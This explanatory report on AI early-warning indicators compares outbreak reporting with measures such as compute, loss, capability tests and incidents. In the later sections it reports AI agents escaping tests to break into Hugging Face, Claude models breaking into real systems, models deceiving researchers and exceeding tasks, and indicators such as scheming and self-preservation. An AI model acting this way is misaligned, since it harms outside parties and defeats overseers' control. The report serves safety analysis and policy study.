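A government could sensibly decide not to report a possible outbreak, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a cluster of illness has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large outbreak, in which case early foreign help would save the country $400 million. Reporting the cluster is then worth $40 million to the country on average. But reporting also carries a 30 per cent chance of restrictions that would cost the country $200 million, or $60 million on average. The country does better by staying quiet, even if an early warning would be worth another $100 million to its neighbours.

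| Change | Average cost of reporting | Average benefit to the country | Better choice for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $40 million | Stay quiet |
| Restrictions become half as likely | $30 million | $40 million | Report |
| The news has a 60% chance of getting out anyway | $24 million | $40 million | Report |
| Reporting brings $30 million in aid | $60 million | $70 million | Report |

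In the third row, a government that does not report the outbreak still has a 60 per cent chance of being found out, and then faces the same risk of restrictions. Reporting therefore adds only $24 million, which is 40 per cent of the original $60 million.

WHO has tried all three approaches. It tries to make restrictions less likely by advising against them. In its May 2026 declaration, it told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) also asks governments to report any measures they take that affect international traffic. But governments can disregard this advice. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained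 that these countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants.

Confidentiality can also limit the harm a country suffers from reporting an outbreak. WHO generally does not share a notification with other governments until it declares an emergency or certain other conditions apply. A ministry can therefore ask for help without immediately alarming its country's trading partners, but those partners have less time to prepare.

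Other rules discourage governments from staying silent. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that governments must, as far as practicable, tell WHO about risks they find outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad. A government therefore gains little by hiding an outbreak if it expects a neighbour's hospital to find the disease within a fortnight. Under the 2024 amendments, if a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, where the earlier text said "may".

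Rewards for reporting are the least developed of the three. The 2024 amendments require WHO to work on removing barriers to vaccines, tests and medicines, but only after it declares an emergency. A government deciding whether to notify WHO about five unexplained deaths can't count on that help, because most notified events never become emergencies. Even after the 2022 mpox declaration, vaccines went to wealthy countries while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none.

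It is hard to tell whether these measures make governments report sooner. Researchers can study outbreaks that came to light late, but they can't count those that died out while a government was still hiding them and were never discovered. At its eightieth session, in 2027, the World Health Assembly is due to review how the amended regulations are working.

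## Which signs of dangerous AI capability are watched now?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and publishing it may cost them money or help their rivals. A government with an unexplained outbreak is in a similar position. People outside the companies have to combine company disclosures with independent tests and failures that become public. The signs fall into five groups, which become visible at different times.

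| Family | What people measure | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing power; how well the model predicts text | Before or during training |
| Capability tests | Which difficult or dangerous tasks the model completes | After training, usually before release |
| Pace of research | How much faster AI is improving, and how much of that is due to AI | After several new models |
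| Behaviour | Deception, resistance to shutdown and similar conduct | During tests and ordinary use |
| Incidents | Real harm and near misses | Afterwards |

### Computing power

Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in operations, or individual calculations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

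Computing power is the earliest sign for any one model, because a company has to reserve the machines before the model exists. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A regulator notified when a run began would have at least that long to prepare.

Computing power is a weak warning sign because it measures the effort put into training a model rather than what the model can do. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year, a rate used as an example in the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below either legal threshold. Frontier models have also probably exceeded the European threshold since GPT-4 in 2023. A sign that appears in every frontier model can't help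 distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies must follow the rules.

### Pretraining loss

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long text, and then:

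loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is the same measure on a different scale.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 and 47 per cent respectively.

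In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal has an indicator and a consequence but no threshold, because he didn't set a number for the first limit.

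The lead time depends on how fast the loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the published figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Across 13 OpenAI models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

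Nobody knows whether the new rate will last. AI may be helping researchers find better training methods, in which case the fall could continue or steepen. But gw thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this view, it applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power that had been sitting idle. If so, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up. OpenAI's next few models will help show which explanation is right.

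The break could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how they divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. Broader capability indices show no matching break. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

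The larger problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, the usual later stage, developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, have roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (The Rupture Brief and Lorica, 2026) reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index. The relationship between loss and capability has changed, as the relationship between searches for flu symptoms and actual flu cases did.

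Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. If companies capped only pretraining, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

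Companies' figures also aren't comparable yet. If two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 450, but one company's software divides the page into 500 tokens and the other's into 750, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. The second model seems much closer to a limit of 0.5, although neither is better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

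A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A highly capable model that never produces the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would slow progress and could be improved over time.

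### Testing what models can do

Capability evaluations test directly for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* for abilities such as giving serious help with cyberattacks. A model could pass one of these levels between tests, so the company also sets alert thresholds at lower test results. In the 2024 version, it aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better training methods, and after every three months of progress in later training. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025.

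Other proposals for early warning developed alongside alert thresholds. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky listed abilities that should oblige a company to have strong protections, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. Other researchers proposed watching for *precursor capabilities*, simpler skills that a model would need first. For example, a model that can find a software flaw and write code to exploit it has two of the skills needed for a complete cyberattack. This resembles working back from an invasion to the steps an army must take first. Neither method gives warning if the remaining steps happen all at once, as they would if one new model acquired all the remaining skills together.

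METR measures general ability with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in only ten minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

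A steady doubling time makes it possible to estimate the notice an alert threshold would give:

lead time = doubling time × number of doublings between the alert and the danger

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 160-hour tasks, about a month of human work, and the alert is set at 40 hours. Going from 40 to 160 hours is two doublings, which takes 7.2 months. If testers run the evaluation every three months, they may learn that a model has reached the alert level three months late, with about four months left. They would have less time if the company was already using a stronger model internally.

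The calculation assumes that the trend will continue and that the test measures the dangerous ability, and neither is certain. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and it had to estimate how long humans would take on some of the longest ones. Models do worse when success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon is therefore stronger evidence about cyberattacks, where it is easy to check whether a program broke in, than about an AI's ability to choose a good research direction.

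A low score can also be misleading because testers may not know how to get the best performance from a model, or because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. A high score is harder to explain away, so a capability evaluation is usually better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one.

Company thresholds also leave much to judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its safety framework, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another applies to models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of that kind. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Assessors may also interpret "significantly"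 differently, as they may "serious" and "unusual" in the rules for reporting outbreaks.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems take over the work of building better AI, all the other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner. Anthropic therefore has a threshold for automated research, which a model can reach in two ways. It could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

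- Anthropic sees or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods normally each grow threefold in a year, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. At double the rate, effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, training methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

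In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This share doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude can also speed up tasks that people lead, or smaller, because the work still has to wait for computers and human review.

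Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so outsiders need other evidence. Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them isn't enough. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Current models are far stronger, but the trial is still a good reason to measure output.

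METR has since examined Anthropic's research from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The uncertainty interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the actual rate could be well below or well above it.

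Outsiders can't narrow that interval themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling can have causes other than AI-driven research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on a general capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced *reasoning models*, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that most of this jump came from OpenAI and that Anthropic's models made a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic's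 acceleration might therefore be the same improvement arriving later, and AI-driven research might have contributed little. METR had access to internal evidence that the blogger lacked, but the earlier jump shows why the third condition in Anthropic's definition is necessary.

Measures of research pace provide less warning than they seem to, because analysts need results from several models to tell a lasting change from one unusually good release. Faster progress also shortens the warning time from every other indicator. If the pace doubles, an alert threshold that would have given seven months' notice gives about three and a half.

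### A forecast that changed

Evidence of this kind led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario "AI 2027", to revise its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

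The forecasters revised their forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Reassessment should work this way, with forecasters publicly changing their minds when a new indication arrives. But the revised forecast rests on that estimate, so it isn't a separate warning sign. If something other than AI turns out to have caused the speedup, both the estimate and the forecast will need correcting.

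### Signs in how models behave

A model can have a dangerous ability without using it, so some indicators concern what models do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts military warning methods to propose seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI systems.

| Indicator | What an observer would see |
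|---|---|
| Scheming | The model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable users or its human operators |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts |
| Self-preserving behaviour | It tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits |
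| Goal misgeneralisation | It behaves well in training but skilfully pursues the wrong goal in a new situation |
| Model and behaviour drift | Its good conduct gradually degrades as people use and update it |

The Institute also proposes warning levels, which depend largely on where these behaviours appear. They are separate from the severity levels in its *Q&A*.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators in research, testing or real use |
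| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that support the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

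Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had appeared in experiments, academic research and real use by February 2026, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 under their definitions. The level would move to 3 if more incidents showed the same pattern in different companies' products or different kinds of work, but not because of a single odd result in one product.

The step to Level 4 is less clear, because the Institute lists four conditions without saying whether one is enough. The indicators also overlap. Suppose a model learns that its developer will replace it, copies itself to another server and hides the evidence. That single incident could count as scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition, and so meet the test of "three or more indicators". Observers who agreed on the facts could easily disagree about the level, and words such as "widespread"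 make this more likely. The Institute left detailed safeguards to later publications, so the levels don't yet carry duties like those Portland attaches to its river gauge.

If models fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, behavioural signs such as deception in a controlled test could appear months or years before a model causes harm. The most dangerous models may not give this warning, because a model that was better at hiding its goals would show fewer signs. A lack of reports would then be weak evidence of safety, as it was when Soviet missile regiments were secretly bound for Cuba.

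### Incidents

Incident records contain the most concrete evidence, because they describe things that have already gone wrong outside a planned test. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) used a public database to count 233 reported incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The total covers many kinds of harm, including fake images and faulty products, so it isn't a direct measure of dangerous capability. It also isn't adjusted for how much people used AI. If use grew by 60 per cent in 2024, incidents per use fell slightly. Greater press interest could also raise the count with no change in the technology.

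Individual cases are more informative than the total. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

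These cases are hard to place on the Institute's scale. They began in tests, which suggests Level 1, but they affected real systems and followed a similar pattern at several companies, which suggests Level 3. Because the scale separates research from real use, it needs a rule for tests that affect real systems.

Incidents are a lagging indicator because outsiders can learn from one only after the model has done something harmful, somebody has noticed and worked out the cause, and the company has decided to disclose it. Companies have the same reasons to hesitate as a government that fears travel bans. Near misses may be especially slow to come out, since there is no victim to complain.

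An incident that has already caused harm can still warn of greater harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered and that it discovered only when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations, which gave it new indicators to watch. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI later slowed development for a time after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs of a critical cyber capability.

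### Adoption and resilience

All five families concern the models themselves. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. Institutions also take time to change how they work. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

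If they are right, a set of warning indicators should also include measures of adoption and resilience. An agency could measure adoption by tracking how many hospitals, banks and power companies let AI systems act without human approval, and how much access those systems have. It could measure resilience by tracking how long organisations take to repair a known software flaw, or how long a hospital could run with its computers down. A model that finds flaws in an hour is much more dangerous if repairs take six months than if they take two days.

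Adoption is a better guide to some dangers than to others. A company that wants AI to run its payroll has to change its procedures, train staff and satisfy auditors, which gives regulators time to watch. A criminal group could break into that company with only one capable model and a few people. Adoption can be just as quick within AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to about a quarter of it in six months. For cyberattacks and automated AI research, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would therefore provide little extra time, although better resilience would still reduce the damage.

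## What happened when AI systems reached the thresholds?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's safety framework at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It required the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

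Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes why the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Its previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected a later model to come close to the threshold, so it decided to protect the next one without waiting to determine whether it had crossed. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

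Under ASL-3, separate AI programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the model. The checks block some legitimate requests and use a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Suppose the protections cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100 units if the model were dangerous. Under the cost-loss rule, they are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. A six-month delay that averted the same loss but cost 20 units would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20 per cent. "Cannot rule out" could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent, so it justifies adding the protections but does not always justify the delay.

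### Why "cannot rule out" became the trigger

Companies would prefer to act on proof that a model is dangerous, but their tests seldom provide it. A test is *saturated* when nearly every new model passes it. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of new models have a dangerous biological ability, and 99 per cent of those pass a quick test of biological knowledge. How useful the test is depends on how many harmless models also pass.

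| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 11% | 1% |

In the top row, a pass and a fail are both informative. In the bottom row, a pass barely changes the original 10 per cent estimate, so it gives the company almost no evidence of danger. A fail would still be reassuring, but few models fail, so the company can no longer easily use the test to show that a model is safe.

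Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Treating doubt as a trigger puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. But once one model has set off the trigger, every stronger model probably will too, as with the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action.

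### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

OpenAI used the same trigger for cyberattacks in August 2026, after other models carried out a real break-in. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

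| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice AI agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were responsible and says so |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out the Critical level for Astra |
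| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | It begins releasing Astra |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own test |

In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on difficult cybersecurity problems. It ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. Astra was not involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had caused the break-in.

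OpenAI's largest interruption to training followed this incident rather than the finding about Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments. After 7 August it also stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier AI company committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

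OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the later rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on one test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI concluded that the model met the definition of Critical.

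The rating didn't stop the release, because the framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, not a halt. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access two days later and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. It had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced the rating. The trigger depended on OpenAI's own judgement of how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough.

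Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute published independent test results that it said supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke into the network, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

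GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a test network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed every time in only about one in 20 sets of 12 attempts. However, the conditions were easier than in a real attack because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

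This test checked the rating but came too late to warn anyone about the release of GPT-6 Astra. It may also be of little use for the next model, which can't score better than 12 out of 12, though it could be faster or cheaper. The institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The result did prompt a reassessment outside the AI companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

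### Harm before the top rating

The break-in at Hugging Face came about four weeks before OpenAI said that any of its models might be Critical, so a warning system based on that level would have given no warning of it.

One reason is that the Critical level is set above what a serious incident requires. A Critical model can attack many well-protected systems, but an intruder needs only one way into one company. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in even though OpenAI rated it only High and it later failed the institute's test. The research prototype carried out most of the break-in, so Sol might not have succeeded alone.

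OpenAI had also designed many of its safeguards for released models, and the prototype was never going to become a public product. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it had turned them off during the original test to measure the danger accurately.

The agents' ability was only part of the danger. OpenAI had given them very hard problems, some possibly impossible, and a very large computing budget. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. OpenAI later built a test to measure this tendency. On the hardest problems, without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did.

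A hypothetical comparison shows why both measurements matter. If a weaker model attempts a break-in in 56 per cent of tests and succeeds in 20 per cent of those attempts, it causes harm in about 11 per cent of tests. If a stronger model succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts but makes one in only 1 per cent of tests, it causes harm in 0.9 per cent. Under a threshold based only on ability, the stronger model would count as more dangerous. That could be right if criminals were using the models, because the intention would come from them.

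The incident gave earlier warning signs, but OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to stop the test in response. The company acknowledged in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". But to know whether a rule that would have stopped the test in June is a good one in general, OpenAI would need to count how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

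OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could let the test continue because they judged that it didn't need stopping. The new rule resembles the one for nuclear plants, which must declare an emergency when a reading passes its threshold. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

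### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quotation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

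This is the clearest case so far of behavioural signs leading to expensive action before a release. OpenAI gave up a new product because of how the model behaved in tests, without waiting for harm outside the company. But outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, had to meet the same standard.

Cancelling a release also doesn't determine how a company uses the model internally. A release check would have missed the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, since nobody planned to release it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, goes further, calling for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement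 learning run continues. These checks would happen early enough to cover models that are never released.

### Thresholds rewritten on approach

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

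| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required for chemical and biological threats |
| Security against theft by powerful governments | A company commitment at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Mostly reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months |

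Anthropic also published a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one. Version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability to assess but had not given a formal threshold. About five months later, Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic also revised its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it still had no clear definition of the ASL-4 safeguards.

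OpenAI has rewritten its framework too. It once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the finding about Astra, OpenAI announced another revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the timing to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. In late September, OpenAI was still working on the new framework.

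The practices OpenAI announced in August were stricter than the old ones. Changing a threshold as a model approaches it can be sensible when new evidence, such as the Hugging Face incident, shows that the old rule missed something. The dispute is mainly about changes that loosen the rules, releasing a company from a duty just as that duty becomes burdensome.

### Would one company's pause help?

Anthropic dropped its promise mainly because other companies might not stop. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A single company may also be unable to put some of the stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

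The argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose four companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year, for a total risk of about 3.9 per cent, and then one of them pauses.

| Response to the pause | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The other three carry on as before | 3.0% |
| The other three gain its customers and staff, move faster, and reach 1.4% each | 4.1% |
| A second company also pauses, and the remaining two reach 1.7% each | 3.4% |

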